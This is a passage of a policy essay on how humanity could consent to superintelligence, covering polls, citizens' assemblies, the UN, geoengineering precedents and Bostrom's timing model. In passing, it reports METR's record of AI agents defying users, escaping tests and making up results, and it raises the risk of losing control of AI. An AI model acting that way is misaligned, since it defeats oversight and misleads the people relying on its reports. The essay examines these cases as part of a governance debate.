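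People also can't leave the planet. For an individual, this is an obstacle in principle to free consent, but it matters much less to a group that can stop the project. The Sarayaku couldn't easily leave their river either, and they needed the company to respect their refusal.

Persuasion is a subtler problem because voters would depend for many of the facts on developers, who know the most about their models and have the most to gain from approval. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents involving Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later walked this back, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

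Independent advisers can have ties to developers as well. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the UK prime minister, was taking up a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. People would have good reason to want advisers without such ties, even though the conflict doesn't show that Clifford's advice was bad. Disclosure rules and public funding for critics could provide them.

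An AI system might also influence the decision about its own successor. Many voters would presumably ask a chatbot what to think, and the company that made it would want a particular answer. Organizers could reduce this influence by having people meet in person and use material that both supporters and opponents had checked. But if a system could manipulate whole populations, consent to it could be free only if sought before its release. Afterwards, the people it had persuaded would believe that they had made up their own minds, and no procedure could correct for that.

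### Renewing consent in stages

Under FPIC, a project that changes over time needs new consent at each phase. For AI, people could decide separately whether a company may train a model, use it internally and release it. Each permission would cover the abilities and safeguards described at the time, and would lapse if these turned out to be different. People would also decide again if the model escaped from a test environment or received a higher risk rating.

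This partly reconciles "prior" with "informed", because people could refuse early and still learn more before each later step. But it only works if people hear about the problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of the leading companies' agents defying what users wanted, escaping from tests or making up results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

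Stages also take time. METR's access to Anthropic for its larger study lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was then improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or three would not have surprised it. If development continued while people studied the evidence, their answer would apply to an outdated model, so the developer would have to wait for it. Amodei has proposed a legal limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, which White writes is meant to keep humans in the loop. It could also give other people time to decide.

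Because the risks of separate stages add up, people could also set a limit for the whole series. To keep the overall risk of extinction below 2% across ten stages with equal, independent risks, each stage could carry at most

1 − 0.98^(1/10) ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. But no one can measure the risk of a new model nearly that precisely. A workable limit would have to refer to things that evaluators can observe, such as whether a model can escape its test environment, and these are only rough signs of the risk that people care about.

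Renewing consent also requires that the project can still be stopped. A people that withdraws its consent to a mine can have the mine closed, but withdrawing consent to an AI system cannot stop it once its developer has lost control. Consent in stages can therefore govern AI only while humans can reliably switch it off. To go further, a developer would need irrevocable consent to the step whose consequences people could least foresee.

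## Who could answer for the world?

Consent in stages requires someone who can answer at each stage. When the oil company CGC came to Sarayaku, the community already had an assembly that could turn it down. Humanity has no comparable body. Several bodies and methods, from the United Nations to opinion polls, could be said to represent it. They differ in who authorized them, whom they leave out, how much the people answering know, and whether anyone has to act on the answer.

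In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly and spoke of "democratic coordination" on safety limits. Sam Altman agreed within hours that developers need to pace themselves. The political theorist Hélène Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future, but it is much less clear who "we" includes.

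### Opinion polls

A poll is the cheapest way to hear from a large population. In late September 2026 the research centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel recruited at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right, and that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. These figures are better evidence of public opinion than a petition such as the 2025 statement on superintelligence, because the panel was recruited at random, whereas people choose whether to sign a petition.

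The wording of the question still matters. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. The share who found the pace too fast, 63%, was almost the same as in AP-NORC's poll, but only 19% called it about right and 2% too slow. The polls were seven months apart, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, many people who seem content with the pace appear to have no firm view of it.

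Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, even with China mentioned in the question. The two in ten who chose rapid development are still a much larger share than the 2% to 8% who tell other pollsters that AI is moving too slowly.

Stating what a project will cost people can change their answer even more. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it added $50. Since 28% were against the centre when no cost was mentioned, a developer who quoted only that result could claim more supporters than opponents. People consent to a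 project as it is described to them, and the first question left out the cost, which mattered most to them.

Opinion also varies between countries. Most people in the 37-country Gallup and Microsoft survey felt good about AI, unlike Americans. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life ran from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States, with a median of 34%. Someone can be excited about AI in daily life and still oppose superintelligence, so these surveys don't measure world opinion on the gravest risk.

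Even a poll that asked people in every country about that risk directly would not be an act of consent. Respondents give an anonymous opinion in a few minutes, on the understanding that nothing follows from it. Some would presumably answer more carefully, or refuse to answer, if they knew that a company would treat their reply as permission. Other Americans also haven't appointed the 2,140 respondents to answer for them. But a poll can undermine a false claim of consent. A company that says the public has agreed to the present pace has to explain why nearly two-thirds of Americans say it is too fast.

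Polls also show that people who agree on caution disagree about who should exercise it. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself as the right overseer, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and only 11% the president. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

### Consultations with AI companies

AI companies can already reach more people than any pollster. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* argues that they could use their models to put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week, and that the heads of these companies may now be better placed than elected leaders to run a global deliberation. But these executives also have the most to gain from a particular answer.

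In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on democratic control of technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organizers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution", about half of which overlapped with the rules Anthropic had already written. Anthropic then trained one model on each set. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The exercise had a modest lasting effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle from it, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

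In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said beforehand that it did not intend the results to be binding. It later formed a team to continue the work. In 2025 it compared its rules for its models with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world, and adopted some of the changes they suggested and rejected others.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since gone much further. Its *Democracy and AI* describes six "Global Dialogues" in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. The organizers recruited people to match various groups in the population, and used AI to translate and guide the discussion. They say that, unlike an ordinary poll, this yields considered judgments after people have faced trade-offs and disagreement. Participants broadly supported limits on AI agents and wanted explanations and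 a way to challenge automated decisions.

In these dialogues, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, which complicates the search for a representative. This may reflect a low opinion of local politicians more than trust in AI. Thinking that AI could decide better is also different from letting it decide, and only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

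The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It lists Google's charitable arm among its funders, and Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners. OpenAI hosted an event for a competition based on the dialogues, where one of its researchers moderated the panel and another was a judge. None of this means that the participants' answers were skewed, but the companies can still use the answers they find helpful and ignore the rest.

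The 2023 exercises also took the product's existence for granted. People could help decide how a chatbot should behave, but not whether its maker should build a more powerful one, so taking part did not amount to consenting to that decision. The Collective Intelligence Project wants more than this and hopes, by 2027, to make public input a routine part of deciding whether to release a model.

### Citizens' assemblies

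A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to represent a population. It hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Its members have time to learn, and they do not face re-election. In November 2025, a Swiss university convened 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland to discuss AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) combines their 20 proposals with a survey of 734 residents. The proposals centre on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

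Forty people are too few to measure opinion. Even for a perfectly random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.25/40) ≈ 0.155,

or more than 15 percentage points. An assembly therefore needs a different claim to authority, which is that its members resemble the population and have thought about the matter properly. The Swiss members were answering a university's invitation, and no government had promised to do what they proposed.

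At the scale of the world, the numbers become awkward. The 2021 Global Assembly on the climate had 100 members. If organizers drew 100 people at random from the world's 8.2 billion, a country of 57 million, about the size of Kenya, would have no member at all with a probability of

(1 − 57/8,200)^100 ≈ 0.50.

With 1,000 members, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. A people as small as the Sarayaku would be absent either way. One remedy is to link a central assembly to many local ones. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes a Global Citizens' Assembly that does this by combining a group chosen by lot with self-organized community meetings. The local meetings include people the lottery misses, but their participants are self-selected.

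In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang make the most ambitious case for such an assembly. They liken the AI race to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone holds position, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a poorer meal. A hunter settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. Landemore and Tang think that companies and countries would rather slow down together than race, but need assurance that their rivals are slowing down too. Evaluators hired by the companies can't provide it, because a rival government has no reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

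The argument depends on everyone preferring cooperation to acting alone. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive and lasting advantage may prefer to act alone, and then no amount of assurance will keep it cooperating. Members chosen by lot also couldn't inspect a training run, so they would have to rely on evaluators to do it. They would still have one advantage over diplomats as witnesses, since neither Washington nor Beijing would have picked them.

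*World citizen assembly about AI announcement* warns that a single early assembly could do harm. A world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and global warming could wait, and governments could have cited that answer for years. Repeated assemblies would lessen this problem. The post also predicts that in most countries AI safety wouldn't come up unless somebody raised it, which shows how much depends on whoever writes the agenda and chooses the experts.

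An assembly may do better with a narrower task than answering for everybody. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, or judge afterwards whether an institution acted legitimately. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, wants the organizers of UN meetings and AI summits to commit to "docking points" where they must consider what such assemblies conclude, though the assemblies would have no power to decide.

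### A worldwide referendum

A referendum would come closer to explicit consent than any sample, because every adult could answer personally. A Daily Maverick columnist who called for one acknowledged objections, including China and uninformed voters. Size is a smaller problem than it seems. About 642 million people voted in India's 2024 general election, and the world has roughly six times as many adults as India has eligible voters.

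Permission to hold the vote is harder to get. The United Nations cannot open polling stations in a country whose government refuses, and a government that rigs its own elections would probably rig this one. Leaving such countries out would exclude the people who already have the least say. Voters would also need to judge evidence that developers partly withhold, then answer only yes or no. If humanity voted against superintelligence, only national laws could make companies stop, so the decision would return to governments.

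### Governments

Only governments can currently give an answer that companies must obey. They can pass laws, inspect data centres and sign treaties. Each state can also refuse in a limited sense, because a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. But refusing a treaty does not protect a state from the effects of AI that others build.

An elected government has some authority from its voters, though few of them chose it for its AI policy. Many governments lack even that authority. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates the world's political systems, found that 72% of people lived under autocracies in 2024. Morrow and colleagues wanted the larger undemocratic states to consent to climate experiments. Such states could make an agreement more effective by signing it, but their signatures would be poor evidence of what their people wanted.

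The US government has the most power over frontier developers but has so far chosen not to use it in this way. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an American executive order of June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence, so developers do not have to ask Washington for permission.

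Governments are signing more agreements on AI, but rival groups of states sign different ones. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories called AI a shared global responsibility. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed up to the China-proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and 34 that joined the United States in a statement favouring AI growth. Governments don't accept a risk of extinction by signing a declaration on sharing AI's benefits.

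Britain wants something closer to an agreement on control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the considerable advantage of including both the United States and China, but most countries are not members and would take part only through the European Union or the African Union, if at all. Promises to disclose risks would help make consent informed, but the proposal as announced includes no requirement to get anyone's permission to build more powerful systems.

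### The United Nations

The UN is the only one of these bodies in which nearly every state has a seat. Its General Assembly set up a dialogue on AI governance by consensus in August 2025, and delegations from 163 countries came to the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). More than 1,000 companies, universities and civil society groups also took part (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*).

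Few other international meetings on AI have been as open, but there were still gaps. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists the changes several coalitions of activists want before the next session: help with visas for people from the Global South, speaking slots for civil society groups from developing countries, and meaningful participation by Indigenous peoples and ethnic minorities.

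The preparations also drew written submissions from more than 1,500 people and organizations, giving a rare chance to compare governments with everyone else. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The other groups volunteered their views and may not represent the public either, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a government would answer as its people would. A minister in a poor country may reasonably fear being left behind more than losing control over AI. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organization of developing countries, likewise calls for international cooperation backed by financing.

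The dialogue's two chairs summarized the areas of agreement in four points, which are reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They said that AI's promise needs to be weighed against its risks, that divides between countries persist, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points seem to require no state to change anything. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the inclusiveness that gives the process its legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. The General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

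The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a separate UN body, supplies evidence. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Its preliminary report, from July 2026, finds that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that developers control most of the evidence about their own models. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, to avoid politicizing the science. That seems wise, and it means the panel has not tried to answer for anyone. Its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

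### Countries without frontier developers

The panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, are not part of major discussions of AI governance. The Geneva meeting has since included many of them. But the panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their governments can vote on an agreement without being able to tell whether anyone is keeping it.

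These countries may have more leverage than they seem to. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argued that India, Singapore and others could play a large part in controlling catastrophic risks from AI. Developers may need data centres in these countries, or workers there to help train models. Such countries have also helped shape international rules on climate and medicine patents. A coalition that controlled something developers needed could withhold it, although a developer that found another supplier could carry on.

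Weaker countries also have a claim under international law to hear about dangerous projects in advance. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drew up articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, including those with only a small chance of causing a disaster. Before authorizing such an activity, a state should assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected, and wait up to six months for their reply. If they ask, it should then consult them and look for an acceptable solution. If they can't agree, it may still go ahead, but must take the other states' interests into account.

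Neighbours therefore have a right to notice and consultation, not a veto. Even that right can have little effect in practice. Uruguay authorized two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina before properly notifying Argentina. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to notify and negotiate, but it let the one mill in operation stay open because Argentina had not proved harmful pollution.

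Lawyers would have to stretch these rules to fit AI. The articles are not a binding treaty, and they apply to harm caused through an activity's physical consequences, such as a polluted river. An AI agent that shut down a foreign power grid might qualify, but mass unemployment probably wouldn't. For a loss of control over AI, the "neighbours" would be every other country. Notifying them all is still feasible, and much easier than getting them all to agree. A government given six months' notice of a large training run and a copy of the risk assessment could at least object before the model existed.

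### People who cannot answer

Even a perfect system of states and referendums would miss many people whose lives are at stake. About 2.4 billion people are under 18. Others are stateless or live under governments that punish dissent, and future generations can't answer at all. A proxy could answer for each group, but the proxy's answer would not be the consent of the people represented.

Parents already act as proxies for their children, but the law limits what they may agree to. Under American rules for medical research, a parent can generally enter a child in a study with more than minor risks only if the child stands to benefit directly. Older children must usually agree as well. A parent of a dying child might accept a dangerous AI project because it could produce a cure. The parent of a healthy child would find the same risk harder to justify, and neither parent could consent for the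 other's child.

Those who might speak for people living under repressive governments include exiles, activists and members of an assembly chosen by lot. They may all know more about what people want than an ambassador does, but nobody at home can remove them. As the Sarayaku found, a company can also favour whichever representative agrees with it.

A newer idea is to use an AI model to predict what absent people would say. The Collective Intelligence Project tests how reliably such models, called "digital twins", reproduce the views of different demographic groups, and whether they distort or erase real preferences. Where nobody can safely run a survey, a good twin might be better than a guess. But the consent would still be only hypothetical, and the company seeking it might also have made the model. The training data also probably contains less from people who can't speak freely.

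Future generations are the hardest to represent. Wales has had a commissioner for them since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot block a decision. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as themselves and others to plan as people living in 2060. The groups planning as people in 2060 paid more attention to long-term projects and less to present complaints. Taking the role of a future person seems to change what people recommend, but nobody can check whether the people of 2060 would agree.

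With extinction, it isn't clear whom the proxy represents. If AI kills everyone, no future people will exist to have been wronged, and philosophers disagree about whether never existing is a loss to anyone. If it doesn't, the decision to build it will still affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. A proxy who counted every possible descendant could also outvote the living on every question. Supporters of AI could appoint one to demand AI's benefits for trillions of people, and opponents could appoint another to demand that those trillions get the chance to live.

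The best argument for proxies is that without them, these people's interests are considered only if someone happens to remember them, and decision-makers tend to discount those who can't vote or protest. The best argument against is that a proxy can make it look as if people consented when nobody did. Both arguments seem right, which is a reason to let proxies demand evidence, raise objections and delay a project, but not waive anyone's rights. Delay has drawbacks too, so a proxy who objects should have to give reasons, and somebody else should be able to reject those reasons.

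## When may people who refuse be overruled?

If a proxy for future generations objects to a project and gives poor reasons, others can reasonably reject the objection. It is harder to say when anyone may overrule people who refuse on their own behalf. Courts have let governments override an Indigenous people's refusal when the government had strong enough reasons, and giving every individual a veto would stop almost everything. But if a majority mistakenly approves a dangerous AI system, the people who voted no may die along with everyone else.

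Geoengineering comes closest to a tested case, because a small group of objectors has already challenged a powerful institution that wanted to study it.

### The balloon over Kiruna

In early 2021, Harvard researchers were preparing an experiment called SCoPEx. They wanted to release calcium carbonate and other particles about 20 kilometres up, to learn how such particles would behave if somebody later used them to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The first flight, planned for June over Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing particles (The Harvard Crimson, 2021). The launch site is in Sápmi, the Sami homeland.

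In February the Saami Council, which represents the Sami, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking the project's advisory committee to cancel the flight. The Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objects that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Sami or Swedish society. At the end of March, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. The corporation attributed the decision to talks with experts, stakeholders and the advisory board, while C2G (2022), in an interview with the Council's vice-president, credits the Council with effectively stopping the experiment in Sweden. The organizers cancelled before anyone had to decide whether the Council had a veto.

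The Saami Council's *Petition* accepts that the test itself might have had little or no effect on the environment. The Council objected that such tests were a first step towards legitimizing the technology. In June 2021 it asked Harvard to stop all work on solar geoengineering, anywhere in the world, in a letter co-signed by 35 Indigenous groups.

The two requests need different justifications. Refusing a launch from Sápmi is a claim about a people's own territory, and others could still hold the test elsewhere. Stopping the research everywhere would decide the matter for people who might want it, including some endangered by global warming. David Keith, one of the lead scientists on SCoPEx, and Joshua Horton have argued that there is a duty to do this research for the sake of poor countries, because climate change will hurt them most.

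The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse thinks universities should give Indigenous views on the environment much more weight. People alive today cannot debate with future generations, and he regards the ecological outlook common among Indigenous groups as the best available substitute. But in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, Risse (2023) concludes that Harvard should respectfully disagree with the Council and find another location. The Harvard Crimson reported that Keith considered moving the test to the United States. Harvard later cancelled the experiment, according to News Minimalist (2024).

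The climate scientist Ken Caldeira called stopping experiments that are "in themselves benign" a very dangerous precedent. Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* also describes his worst case, in which a desperate government hastily deploys geoengineering without understanding it. This is a good argument for allowing a balloon flight that releases nothing. It is much less useful to an AI developer, because tests of AI agents have already harmed outsiders, and a company can start using a model as soon as it has trained it.

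### Consent from the research stage

The philosopher Kyle Whyte argued in 2012 that researchers need to involve Indigenous peoples before research on solar radiation management begins. In the abstract reproduced in Turtle Talk's *Kyle Whyte on Indigenous Peoples and Solar Radiation Management*, Whyte complains that the few existing proposals for a consent process would convene Indigenous peoples only after scientists had planned the research, or even started it. Whyte writes that consent or dissent after the fact "is meaningless". He requires that Indigenous peoples help design the consent process and that researchers treat them as sovereigns of their territories, even where the state does not.

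Whyte is also suspicious of the main argument for the research, that geoengineering may be the lesser of two evils. If the alternative is a climate disaster, anyone who objects seems to be choosing the disaster, and their dissent no longer counts. Whyte says people have used arguments like this throughout history to silence Indigenous peoples. AI companies make a similar argument when they say that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same thing. The argument may be correct, but it can be used against any refusal, so it needs evidence that there are only two options.

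In a later article, *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses*, Whyte goes further and doubts that Indigenous peoples are in a position to give or refuse meaningful consent to geoengineering. They are not members of the United Nations, many states don't recognize them as sovereign, and they never agreed to the colonial conditions that made them vulnerable to climate change. An Alaska Native interviewee quoted in the article recalled that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs had settled formerly nomadic communities on navigable water because freight was easy to deliver there. Those villages may now have to move. Presenting geoengineering as Indigenous peoples' best hope leaves out other things they have requested for decades, such as control over their land.

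Taken too far, this argument would mean that no Indigenous people could consent to anything, which would insult the nations that have chosen to build data centres. Whyte accepts that everyone consents under some conditions they didn't choose, but thinks domination is different. It seems right to conclude only that a people who go along with one project have not thereby endorsed the technology, or the situation that made the project look attractive.

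### Refusal by people who caused the problem

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that a refusal of solar geoengineering can lose its authority, and that others may override it, when the people refusing are the main contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. The argument has some merit, because someone who sets fire to a neighbour's house has little right to stop the fire brigade from crossing his garden to put it out.

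But many of the actual objectors did little to cause climate change. Arctic Indigenous peoples have not been the main contributors, according to the Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security*. Global Forest Coalition's *Not Our Solution* reports that African environment ministers have called for an agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Martel (2019) describes similar opposition among Pacific islanders, who have barely contributed to the crisis. The principle would apply to a rich country with high emissions, though many of its citizens may have emitted very little, and even heavy polluters keep the right not to be killed by the remedy.

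The argument has no close counterpart that would help AI developers. They most often promise to solve diseases and ageing, which the people who refuse advanced AI did not cause. Chatbot users have helped to pay for the AI race, but so far that has mostly added to the danger. If causing a problem weakens the right to block a remedy, that right is weakest for the developers themselves and the governments that encouraged them. They created the risk, so they are badly placed to veto a pause or an inspection meant to reduce it.

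### The people who would die waiting

A refusal also affects people who would have benefited. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for counting them. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a risky operation that a patient with severe heart disease must decide whether to have. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

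His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep their bodies as healthy as a 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

If it only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

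Bostrom then supposes that safety research gradually lowers the risk, and asks how long it is worth waiting. In his basic timing model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast research reduces the risk. If the risk halves every year, *r* is about 0.69 and the formula gives a launch threshold of 3.4% risk. Starting from 20%, reaching that threshold takes about two and a half years. If research cuts the risk by only 10% a year, the threshold is nearly 19%, because waiting lowers the risk so slowly.

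These results depend heavily on the death rate. The model's rate of one in 40 a year would mean about 205 million deaths annually, but the actual figure is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.76% of the world's population, because most people are fairly young. Using 0.76% instead, with the risk still halving every year, lowers the acceptable risk from 3.4% to about 1% and lengthens the wait from a starting risk of 20% to more than four years. Delay still does harm, but over the next few years it probably does about a third as much as in the model.

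Bostrom also thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Refusal could therefore harm the weak as well as protect them, since a healthy and prosperous majority could vote to wait while a dying minority ran out of time. He leaves future generations out of his calculations and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

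Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that an average person offered the chance to live to 1,000 would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Launching anyway, on the theory that people misunderstand their own interests, would be extreme paternalism. A heart patient decides about their own operation, but under Bostrom's model everyone would undergo the operation, including people who feel well and have refused.

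### Imposing a risk and withholding a cure

Humanity can end a delay but can't reverse its own extinction, which is a common reply to concerns about the harms of delay. But someone who dies of cancer during the delay has also suffered an irreversible loss. Extinction differs in that it also prevents later generations from existing. Delays can also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban, or drive the work to less scrupulous countries.

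Stopping a technology can sometimes cause harm. The United Nations (2025) warns of a "termination shock" if a country began spraying particles to cool the Earth and then suddenly stopped, because the warming the particles had masked could return very quickly. A society that had handed its hospitals and power grids over to an AI system might similarly be unable to switch it off safely. People therefore have a stronger reason to refuse at the start than later, when refusing would have become dangerous.

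A better reply distinguishes imposing a harm from withholding a benefit. If you need a kidney and I refuse to give you mine, you might die, but you still aren't allowed to take it from me. Being badly affected by my refusal doesn't give you a right to put me in danger.

A ban on superintelligence is harder to justify than refusing to donate a kidney, because it stops other people from offering a cure. A government would need a very good reason to forbid a stranger from giving a patient a kidney. A 2% chance that the operation would kill everyone in the hospital would be one. The patient has a strong claim to help, but not to help that endangers other patients without their agreement.

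This favors people who refuse a deadly risk over people who want the benefits, but it doesn't let the first group ignore the second. Governments that slow down superintelligence should look harder for other ways to save the same lives, such as narrower medical AI. Finding them would also make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom estimates that if age-related decline were to slow by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of death than they now face in waiting ten.

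### One mistaken yes, one mistaken no

People who want only the common good can still disagree about whether something is safe, and then it matters how many of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country decides for all of them.

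Suppose that a project is in fact harmful, and that each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten actors independently judge a harmful project, each with a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen without greed or recklessness, although AI companies also have commercial reasons to be optimistic.

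Vetoes have the same problem in reverse. If any of ten actors can block a good project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, and he stayed there. Their modern example is the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

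One proposal is for the actors to hold a majority vote and abide by it. If approval required six of the ten, the chance that they would approve the harmful project would fall to about 0.015%. A group could also let a minority block a project without giving every member a veto. If blocking required three objectors, the ten would wrongly stop a good project about 7% of the time.

Real errors are less independent than this. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers, who read the same papers, so the companies may well make the same mistakes. If all ten were always wrong together, the error rate would be 10% under any of these rules.

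It also matters who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among those able to act, but they note that this can leave out anyone who judged the project too dangerous and so never developed the ability. A vote among frontier developers would have this bias, since people who think nobody should build superintelligence don't usually become frontier developers. Bostrom and colleagues also mention the moral case for including everyone affected, but don't settle it.

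Critics worry that deferring to the group would stop useful dissent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity and the punishment of dissenters already suppress too many initiatives. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgment of most of his peers. But publishing a document doesn't expose the whole world to a risk of death, and competition currently pushes AI developers to go ahead.

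The calculation treats wrongly approving a project and wrongly blocking one as equally likely, but one mistake may be worse than the other. A group that blocks a good project can vote again later with better evidence, though people will have died in the meantime. Wrongly approving a superintelligence could leave nobody to vote again. This is a reason to make approval harder than refusal, but not so hard that one mistaken person can block a project forever.

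### What a majority may not approve

Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. If 60% of humanity consented, about 3.3 billion people would not have consented. Outvoted citizens usually have good reasons to accept the result of a fair vote, such as the chance to win the next one. These reasons are much weaker if the decision may kill the people who were outvoted.

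Constitutions and human rights treaties protect people from majorities for this reason. A right to life can't forbid every road or mine that might kill someone. But if a society may not force people to play Nozick's game of Russian roulette, a majority vote doesn't make it permissible, even if everyone would share a large prize.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They derive this duty from the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against irreversible harm. If they are right, a government couldn't escape the duty by winning a referendum. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope.

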